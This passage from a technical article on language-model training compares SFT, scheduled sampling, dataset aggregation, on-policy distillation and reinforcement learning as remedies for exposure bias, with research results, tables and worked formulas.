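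The comparison may favour feature matching, because the table gives the best results for each method and more settings were tried for feature matching than for SFT. Chang and colleagues' experiments suggest that picking the best of many results can add about a point by luck, but the gap here is more than six points. Feature matching also took about 36 hours for one pass over the programming questions, compared with half an hour for SFT, though its code hadn't been optimised. It was tested only on models of up to 7 billion parameters.

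### Predicting the results of reinforcement learning

Many developers use SFT to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, so they want to choose the fine-tuned model that will perform best after both stages. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) studied this choice with maths problems in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*. They fine-tuned hundreds of models in different ways on solutions written by stronger models, continued with reinforcement learning, and measured accuracy on seven maths tests before and after this second stage.

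High accuracy after SFT was often a misleading guide to accuracy after reinforcement learning. A 12-billion-parameter Mistral model kept improving for up to four passes over its SFT data, but more than two passes brought no further gain in its accuracy after reinforcement learning. SFT raised a small Qwen3 model's accuracy substantially, but more SFT made its results after reinforcement learning worse. Training on only the shortest solutions gave better scores than training on a random selection before reinforcement learning, but worse scores after it.

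Validation loss predicted the final results better. This table shows the rank correlation between the predicted and actual order of the models after reinforcement learning, for SFT runs that used data drawn from the same dataset but differed in the number of examples and passes.

| Prediction based on | Llama3-8B | Mistral-NeMo-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after SFT | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Validation loss after SFT | 0.94 | 0.90 |
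| Pass@64 after SFT | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Pass@64 is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 64 attempts. Kang and colleagues estimated it from 256 attempts per problem. If $c$ of $n$ attempts are correct, the chance that a random selection of $k$ includes a correct one is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

A problem that a model solves in 4 of 256 attempts scores 1.6% on ordinary accuracy but 69% on pass@64. Reinforcement learning, like coverage, depends on whether any attempt is correct.

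Their results also help explain why the loss is useful here. As a model makes more passes over its SFT data, it becomes more confident in one way of answering. Its accuracy can keep rising, but other ways of answering become less likely, which raises the validation loss when a reference answer uses one of them. Kang and colleagues found that the models whose loss had risen the most gained the least from reinforcement learning. This applies only to the loss measured before reinforcement learning, which may itself raise the loss, as it did in the experiments by Jelassi and colleagues.

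Kang and colleagues didn't use validation loss to compare models trained on different SFT datasets, because each dataset has its own style and its own lowest achievable loss. Pass@64 doesn't have this problem, and its correlations with the final ranking were 0.94 and 0.98, compared with 0.69 and 0.70 for ordinary accuracy. But it takes a lot of compute, because every candidate model has to answer every problem at least 64 times.

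### Why the studies disagree

The reason two models' losses differ matters more than which loss is lower. In the 224 single-pass runs by O'Neill and colleagues, a high loss usually came from a learning rate too low for the model to learn the task or too high for stable training, and either problem would also make the answers worse. When the same group varied the number of passes, the loss rose mainly because the models were overfitting, and the judges' scores didn't get worse. The tasks and judges were the same in both experiments, so holding the number of passes fixed was enough to make the loss informative. Chang and colleagues instead fixed the settings and compared models from different points in training, so it isn't surprising that their results look more like those of the experiment on passes.

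The spread of the losses also affects the correlation. Suppose an increase of one nat in the loss lowers accuracy by $b$ points, the losses of the candidate models have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and everything else that affects accuracy adds a scatter of $s$ points. The correlation between loss and accuracy is then

$$\rho = -\frac{b\sigma}{\sqrt{b^2\sigma^2 + s^2}}.$$

With $b = 80$ and $s = 3$, a spread of 0.05 nats gives a correlation of −0.8. If the spread is only 0.01 nats, the correlation is −0.26, although the effect of loss on accuracy is the same. O'Neill and colleagues saw this in two of their 16 groups of runs, where the losses were close together and the correlation was slightly positive, at 0.13. They also tried Muon, an alternative to the usual training algorithm. It matched or lowered the best loss on all four tasks, but never lowered it by more than 0.012 nats, and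 the judge found no clear improvement in the answers.

A developer can use validation loss to rule out clearly worse settings, provided that the candidates share the same base model, dataset and number of training passes. When the remaining candidates have similar losses, the developer should compare their generated answers to at least a few hundred questions. If the answers are about equally good, the last checkpoint of a stable run is a reasonable default.

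The right choice also depends on what the model is for. The overconfidence that comes from extra passes does little harm if the model will give one answer to each question on a familiar task, but it is harmful if reinforcement learning comes next or if users will ask for many different attempts. A developer who needs the model to keep its other skills, such as following new instructions or writing Java, has to test those skills directly, because the validation set contains no examples of them.

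## What training on the model's own answers changes

If reference prefixes cause the gap between a model's scores and the quality of its own answers, training the model on prefixes it generated should close that gap. Researchers have tried this in several ways since 2015, and their results help show whether the explanation is right. The methods differ in where the prefix and the target come from and how much feedback the model gets.

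| Method | Who writes the prefix | Source of the target | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Reference author | Reference answer | One token at each position |
| Scheduled sampling | Reference author and model, mixed | Reference answer | One token at each position |
| Dataset aggregation | Model | Expert who sees the model's prefix | One token at each position |
| On-policy distillation | Model | Teacher model | Teacher's probabilities at each position |
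| Reinforcement learning | Model | None | One grade for the whole answer |

Two methods from earlier sections fall between these rows. Feature matching scores short continuations that the model writes from reference prefixes, and teacherless training removes the prefix without replacing it with the model's own text.

### Scheduled sampling

For each token of the reference answer, scheduled sampling feeds the model the reference token with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise a token sampled from the model's own prediction. The loss then compares the model's next prediction with the next reference token, even if the prefix contains tokens the model generated.

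The probability $\epsilon$ starts close to 1, because early samples are of little use, and falls as training goes on. One of the schedules that Bengio and colleagues propose is

$$\epsilon_i = \frac{k}{k + e^{i/k}},$$

where $i$ counts the training batches and $k$ sets the speed. With $k = 1000$, half of the input tokens come from the model after about 6,900 batches.

Scheduled sampling raised the captioning network's BLEU-4 score from 28.8 to 30.6, and the parser's F1 score, a measure of how much of the sentence structure it gets right, from 86.5 to 88.1. A control experiment in captioning suggests that the model's own mistakes explain only part of the gain. Replacing reference words with words drawn at random from the whole vocabulary still raised BLEU-4 to 29.2, and produced more than half of the improvement on CIDEr, another measure of overlap with human captions. Random words don't resemble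 the model's mistakes, so that part of the gain must come from something else, such as the regularising effect that Schmidt described. Bengio and colleagues say they can't tell whether the parser improved because of less overfitting or a smaller mismatch between training and use.

### When the target no longer fits

Ranzato's example "I took a walk walk" shows that a reference target can clash with a prefix the model has changed. In 2015, Ferenc Huszár objected more generally that scheduled sampling trains a model toward the wrong distribution, even with unlimited data.

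Suppose half of the reference answers to a question are "Yes, please" and half are "No, thanks". Under teacher forcing, "please" always follows "Yes", so a well-trained model never writes "Yes, thanks". Now suppose the program replaces the first word with one of the model's own 20% of the time. The model's word has nothing to do with which reference answer the program is using, so after a sampled "Yes" the target is "thanks" half the time. The prediction that minimises the loss is therefore

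$$P(\text{please} \mid \text{Yes}) = 0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9.$$

A model that minimises this loss will mismatch the two words in 10% of its answers. If the program always uses the model's words, as it does towards the end of the schedule, the share rises to 50%. The first word then carries no information about the second, so the model learns to ignore it.

Ignoring a wrong prefix can occasionally help a model reach the right answer. In the pens problem, scheduled sampling would show the model "38 − 6 =" with the target "30", which trains it to write a false equation that ends in the right answer. But a model that learns to rely less on its prefix will also rely less on correct prefixes, and Korakakis and Vlachos (2021) found that scheduled sampling makes models worse at continuing from them.

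The method is also awkward for large models, because the program has to switch between generating and training at every step. Cen, Liu and colleagues (2024) revived it in *Bridging the Training-Inference Gap in LLMs by Leveraging Self-Generated Tokens* by generating the mixed answers in batches between rounds of training. They replace only 20% of the tokens and add the ordinary SFT loss. In the "Yes, please" example, this would reduce the mismatched answers from 10% to 5%.

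Their second method changes the target to fit the prefix. The model writes a whole answer. The program then adds the reference answer to the prompt and has the same model predict what the next token should be at each position of its original answer. Only positions where this token differs from the original one count towards the loss. In one example, the model calculates 3 × 160,000 + 2,000 as 484,000, and the correction changes one digit to make it 482,000. Cen and colleagues report that the two methods improved on the baselines overall in summarisation, general questions and maths. The second method requires a model that can identify its mistake when given the reference answer.

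### Asking an expert

Cen and colleagues compare their correction method to dataset aggregation (DAgger), developed by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, in which an expert supplies the right action for each state the learner reaches. After each round of attempts, the program adds these examples to the dataset and retrains the learner on the whole dataset. In the pens problem, the expert would see the wrong "38" and write what should come next, perhaps a correction. The target always fits the prefix, so Huszár's objection doesn't apply.

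Theoretical results are mixed on how much this helps. As noted earlier, a learner that can question the expert does no better in the worst case than one that only has demonstrations. But *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent result by Sriraman and others for experts whose demonstrations contain errors. In that setting, the number of examples needed to learn from demonstrations alone can grow exponentially with the length of the task. A learner that makes its own attempts needs far fewer if it knows how the demonstrations went wrong.

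A human expert would need too much time to annotate every token of every new answer in every round. A stronger language model can do this quickly, because one pass over the student's answer gives the stronger model's probabilities at every position.

### On-policy distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) points out that SFT on a teacher's answers is a form of distillation in which the student learns from one sampled token at each position instead of the teacher's full distribution. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher scores each token. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (2026) describes this as combining the data of on-policy learning with the dense feedback of distillation.

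The method goes back to two groups. According to *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, Gu and others set the problem up as minimising a reverse KL divergence on the student's own text, while Agarwal and others put on-policy and off-policy training into one family of objectives. The common version of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln \frac{p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right].$$

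This is the KL divergence between whole answers, as in the earlier identity, but in the opposite direction, so the prefixes come from the model. With the sign flipped, each term acts as a reward for one token. If the student writes "38" with probability 0.45 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the reward is $\ln(0.01/0.45)$, or −3.8. If the student then writes "−" with probability 0.95 and the teacher gives it 0.90, the reward is only −0.05.

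In this example, a teacher that predicts text will tend to continue from "38 − 6 =" with "32", just as the student does, so its feedback may not teach the student to go back and fix the "38". Training discourages the "38" itself, but it usually treats the sampled prefix as fixed, so the penalty on the "38" doesn't include the harm it does to later tokens.

An experiment in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) suggests that teachers do tend to continue in the same way as the student's text. The researchers told a teacher to reason in Spanish. Students almost always switched to Spanish too, except those trained on their own text with reverse KL, which largely stayed in English. Piskorz and colleagues suspect that the teacher, when given an English prefix, still assigned a high probability to more English despite its instructions.

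### Repairing compressed models

The most striking evidence for the diagnosis comes from compressed models. In *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) reduced the weights of small models from 16 bits each to fewer than three, which left the models unable to solve any maths or coding problems. Teacher-forced distillation then restored performance on short answers much better than on long ones. Across six Qwen3 models, scores recovered to 86% of their original level on multiple-choice tests that require no generation, 56% on GSM8K and 27% on MATH-500. MATH-500 problems are harder than those in GSM8K, and their solutions are about three times as long.

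On a sample of MATH-500, the smallest model, compressed to 2.79 bits per weight, hit the length limit before finishing in 95% of its attempts and ended in a loop in 70%. After on-policy distillation, these figures fell to 53% and 17%, compared with 27% and 12% for the uncompressed model.

Chen and colleagues then compared on-policy distillation with further teacher forcing, using the same starting models, prompts and number of training steps. These are the MATH-500 scores:

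| Model | Bits per weight | Start | More teacher forcing | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2.79 | 10.0% | 15.6% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.88 | 2.6% | 8.2% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.79 | 20.6% | 23.2% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.88 | 8.4% | 15.8% | 24.2% |

On-policy distillation also won on GSM8K and two coding tests for all four models, so it won all 16 comparisons. Tripling the number of teacher-forced maths steps didn't close the gap. In most cases, the gain didn't depend on a stronger teacher, since the 1.7-billion-parameter student learned from its own uncompressed version.

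These results are what we would expect from exposure bias, but the two methods differ in more than the prefix. The on-policy models also received a reward for each correct answer, and their loss used reverse KL, while teacher forcing used forward KL. Any of these three differences could have caused part of the gain. Compressed models are also an extreme case. One was so damaged at the start of training that its average entropy was about 10 nats per token, equivalent to choosing evenly among tens of thousands of tokens.

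For Qwen3-4B at 1.88 bits, the on-policy stage took 57 GPU-hours, compared with 820 for the teacher-forced stage before it, but it also ran for only 260 steps instead of 6,400. Each on-policy step used more GPU time, about 0.22 GPU-hours compared with 0.13, even though it processed 32 or 64 answers instead of 768.

### Changing one thing at a time

The direction of the KL divergence can affect a model's answers even with the same prefix. Forward KL averages over tokens the teacher would generate, and reverse KL averages over tokens the student would generate. Suppose the next token should be a number, and the teacher assigns equal probability to "36" and "thirty-six".

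| | "36" | "thirty-six" | "38" | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 49.9% | 49.9% | 0.2% | – | – |
| Student A | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.76 | 0.68 |
| Student B | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.21 | 0.74 |

Student B gets the number wrong a fifth of the time, but forward KL still strongly favours it because student A almost never writes "thirty-six". Reverse KL slightly favours student A. Switching from forward to reverse KL may therefore improve accuracy for a reason unrelated to exposure bias.

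Piskorz and colleagues separated these effects by independently varying whether the student or the teacher wrote the prefix, the direction of the KL divergence, and the learning rate. Their students had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and learned medical questions, science questions and number puzzles from teachers with 7 or 8 billion. For the Llama students, the best average accuracy was 72% with student-written text and 73% with teacher-written text. Accuracy with forward KL stayed between 71% and 73% whichever text and learning rate they used, while accuracy with reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72%.

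The formulas help explain why reverse KL is so sensitive. With forward KL, the gradient on a token's score is the student's probability minus the teacher's, which can't exceed 1 in size. With reverse KL, the gradient contains the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, which has no upper limit. It is also multiplied by the student's probability, so a good token gets almost no gradient when the student gives it a probability near zero, which is common on teacher-written text.

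The one benefit of training students on their own text was 10% to 15% higher accuracy on number puzzles with four numbers instead of the three used in training. This held for either direction of KL, but the advantage didn't reliably last through later reinforcement learning. The students that did best after reinforcement learning had first trained on teacher-written text, and their accuracy on the harder puzzles was near zero when reinforcement learning began.

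This is strong evidence that a model doesn't always have to train on its own text, but we can't conclude much from it about long answers, because the teachers' answers averaged only 94 to 135 tokens. In the earlier measurements of exposure bias, the harm was small at that length and noticeable only over several hundred tokens. Piskorz and colleagues also tested maths problems with answers averaging 622 tokens, where student-written text with reverse KL gave the highest accuracy, but they ran each condition only once.

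### The student's old answers

On-policy distillation normally generates new answers throughout training, so that the prefixes match the model as it changes. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the answers need to be new. The student wrote one answer to each maths problem before training, then trained on those same answers throughout, with the same loss as in on-policy distillation.

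Training on old answers worked better than training on new ones in 14 of 17 teacher–student pairs, and trailed by 0.1 to 2.6 percentage points in the other three. With equal limits on answer length, the largest advantage at the end of training was 13.1 points. Old answers should have done worse if a mismatch between training prefixes and current behaviour were the main problem. Reusing answers also made training up to 11.4 times faster, because neither the student nor the teacher had to run on new text at every step.

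Old answers had a smaller advantage when the two models were more similar at the start. Zhao and colleagues measured this similarity as the share of each model's 64 most likely next tokens that also appeared in the other's top 64. Where the overlap was around 60%, old answers usually won by several points. For a pair with 89% overlap, the two methods tied. Across all 17 pairs, the correlation between overlap and the advantage of old answers was −0.73.

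The old answers still had to come from the student. When Zhao and colleagues used answers written by the teacher instead, accuracy was lower in both pairs where they tried it. This is nearly a direct test of whose prefixes work best, and it supports the exposure bias account. The test isn't quite clean because the loss gives feedback only on the tokens in the text, so changing the author changes those tokens as well as the prefixes. The old answers must also be reasonably good. Fresh answers worked better when the student was a base model with no instruction tuning.

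### When the teacher loses its way

One possible reason fresh answers are worse to train on than old ones is that the teacher's predictions are a poor guide for them. During on-policy distillation, answers often grow longer and fill up with repeated self-correction. The teacher then has the student's problem in reverse, because it has to make predictions after prefixes it would never have written.

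In *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026) had a 1.5-billion-parameter student begin solutions to competition problems and a 32-billion-parameter teacher finish them. As the student's part got longer, the teacher reached the right answer less often and became less confident about the next token. The teacher stayed considerably more confident on its own text. Some of the fall in accuracy is expected, because a long solution that has gone wrong is harder to correct than a short one.

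An unsure teacher gives little information. If it considers every token equally likely, the $\ln p_{\text{teacher}}$ part of the reward is the same for all of them, so only the student's own probabilities determine which tokens get a higher reward. Such uncertainty may be why raising the limit on answer length during training eventually stopped helping. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, results improved from 3,000 to 9,000 tokens, levelled off around 16,000 and got worse at 39,000.

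Their remedy adds a reward for tokens after which the teacher is more confident about what comes next. This raised a 7-billion-parameter student's average score on six maths and coding tests by 2.57 points. But a teacher can be very confident even when continuing from a mistake.

In *Backtracking When It Strays*, Wang and colleagues call the teacher's difficulty "reversed exposure bias" and have the teacher take over before the student's text becomes too unfamiliar. The student writes one reasoning step at a time, and a program checks the probability the teacher assigns to each step. If that probability falls below a threshold, the program goes back to the last sound point and the teacher continues from there. The threshold is lower where the teacher's predictions allow several reasonable continuations. The training example keeps the student's faulty steps and adds the teacher's correction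 after them, so the student learns what to write after a mistake. Accuracy rose by about 3% on average.

That last method is SFT on text that contains errors and corrections, like the reasoning data that reduced the blind spot in Tsui's experiments. So a developer can train a model to recover from mistakes without generating new answers at every training step.

### Improvements that keep the reference prefix

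If only the model's own prefixes could reduce exposure bias, changing the target alone shouldn't help. Wang, Kacuila and colleagues (2026), in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, found that it does. All their training text came from the teacher. They compared "soft" labels, the teacher's full distribution over the next token, with a mixture of soft labels and "hard" ones, the single token that the teacher actually wrote. With $\ell(s)$ for the KL divergence between teacher and student after prefix $s$, they define exposure bias as

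$$\mathrm{EB} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{student}}[\ell(s)] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{teacher}}[\ell(s)],$$

which is the difference between the two errors whose ratio appeared earlier.

Mixed labels improved the student's answers and made it match the teacher more closely on the student's own text, but less closely on the teacher's text. With invented numbers, the error on teacher text might rise from 0.10 to 0.12 while the error on student text falls from 0.30 to 0.25. Exposure bias, the difference between the two errors, would then fall from 0.20 to 0.13, although the student never trained on its own text. A developer who chose between the two students by teacher-forced error would pick the one that gives worse answers.

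Their explanation divides an answer into "bridges", where the next token must be exact, and "gardens", where many tokens would do. Hard labels concentrate probability on one token, which is safer on bridges, while soft labels preserve variety in gardens. The gain needs explaining because hard and soft labels lead to the same ideal model when data and capacity are unlimited. With limited data, hard labels probably make the student more decisive, so it leaves the teacher's path less often. The best versions of the method beat on-policy distillation in their tests and took 9.7 times fewer resources to train.

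In at least one task, training on the model's own choices hurt performance. Hu and Ji (2026), in *S2LMR*, studied a retriever, a program that searches a very long text for the passages needed to answer a question, one after another. They trained one version on the correct earlier passages and another on the passages the model had picked. With 400,000 passages to choose from, the version trained on its own picks failed to find the first passage 10% of the time, compared with less than 3% for the version trained on correct ones. It also ranked a wrong passage at or above the right one in 12% of examples, compared with 4% for the other version.

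Exposure bias can't explain the difference in either direction, because the model has no earlier picks when it looks for the first passage. Hu and Ji attribute the difference to noise. When an early pick is wrong, training on the next step teaches the model to match a correct target to an irrelevant history. The same network handles every step, so this training also affects how it looks for the first passage. This is Huszár's objection in a setting where nobody adjusts the target to fit the prefix. The retriever chooses from a fixed list instead of writing text, so the numbers don't carry over to language models.

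### What a single grade changes

Reinforcement learning also trains on the model's own answers, but it has no target token. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and a program or another model grades each one. Training then makes the tokens in above-average answers more likely. Suppose the model tries the pens problem four times and is right once. If right answers get a grade of 1 and wrong ones get 0, the average grade is 0.25. Each token in the right answer gets a weight of +0.75, and each token in the wrong answers gets −0.25.

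This feedback is much coarser than a teacher's. The correct subtraction after "38" gets the same penalty as the "38" itself, and it takes many repetitions to tell the two apart. If all four attempts fail, all the weights are zero and the model learns nothing. For this reason, Chen and colleagues had to repair their compressed models with teacher forcing before they could use rewards.

In return, the grade doesn't depend on wording, and a model that corrects its "38" earns full marks. Reinforcement learning can therefore reward recovery even if no teacher demonstrates it. Reinforcement learning also removes several causes of the gap at once, since it uses the model's own prefixes, judges whole answers and accepts alternatives that SFT would penalise. So when it beats SFT, as in the coding experiments by Jelassi and colleagues, we can't tell from the result how much of the gain came from the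 change of prefix.

### Forgetting and borrowed style

Training a model on its own text might also help it keep the skills it already has. Several groups have reported that on-policy methods cause less forgetting than SFT. But in the controlled comparison by Piskorz and colleagues, the learning rate affected forgetting far more than the source of the text. Average scores on seven tests of other skills changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower learning rate and fell by 11 to 14 points at the higher one. At equal learning rates, students trained on teacher-written text usually forgot slightly less.

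The direction of the KL divergence may matter too. Di and colleagues treat the model's starting state as an extra teacher and work out which distribution minimizes each loss when teachers disagree. For forward KL, it is the ordinary average of the teachers' distributions. For reverse KL, it is their geometric mean, rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose there are two possible answers, and one teacher gives the correct one a probability of 90% while the other gives it 50%. Forward KL then leads to 70% and reverse KL to 75%, so reverse KL preserves more of the first teacher's knowledge. But if the second teacher gives the correct answer only 0.01%, forward KL leads to 45% and reverse KL to 3%. Reverse KL can therefore preserve an ability or remove it, whether or not the model wrote the prefixes itself.

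Ordinary SFT may also look bad in these comparisons because the reference answers come from a different model. In 2026 experiments, researchers fine-tuned open models on other models' replies to everyday chat requests. Several of the fine-tuned models became much worse at maths problems that need long reasoning, even when the replies came from a stronger model, but kept most of their accuracy on multiple-choice questions. A small amount of further training on chat replies that the model had written before fine-tuning usually reversed most of the loss, although those replies were unrelated to the maths tests. Starting the model's answer with some of its original text also helped.

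Fine-tuning more likely made the models adopt an unfamiliar style of reasoning, which they used badly, than caused a lasting loss of ability. A lasting loss wouldn't disappear so easily. Zhao and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Adding a round of SFT on the teacher's answers before distillation brought the two models' predictions slightly closer together but lowered the student's final accuracy.

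Borrowed style and exposure bias are easy to confuse because both harm long answers more than short ones, both can leave the teacher-forced loss low, and training on the student's own text helps with both. Fine-tuning a model on correct solutions that it wrote itself could help tell them apart. The style would be familiar, but the prefixes would still contain few mistakes. If the model remained much worse at continuing from its own faulty steps than from correct ones, style couldn't be the reason.
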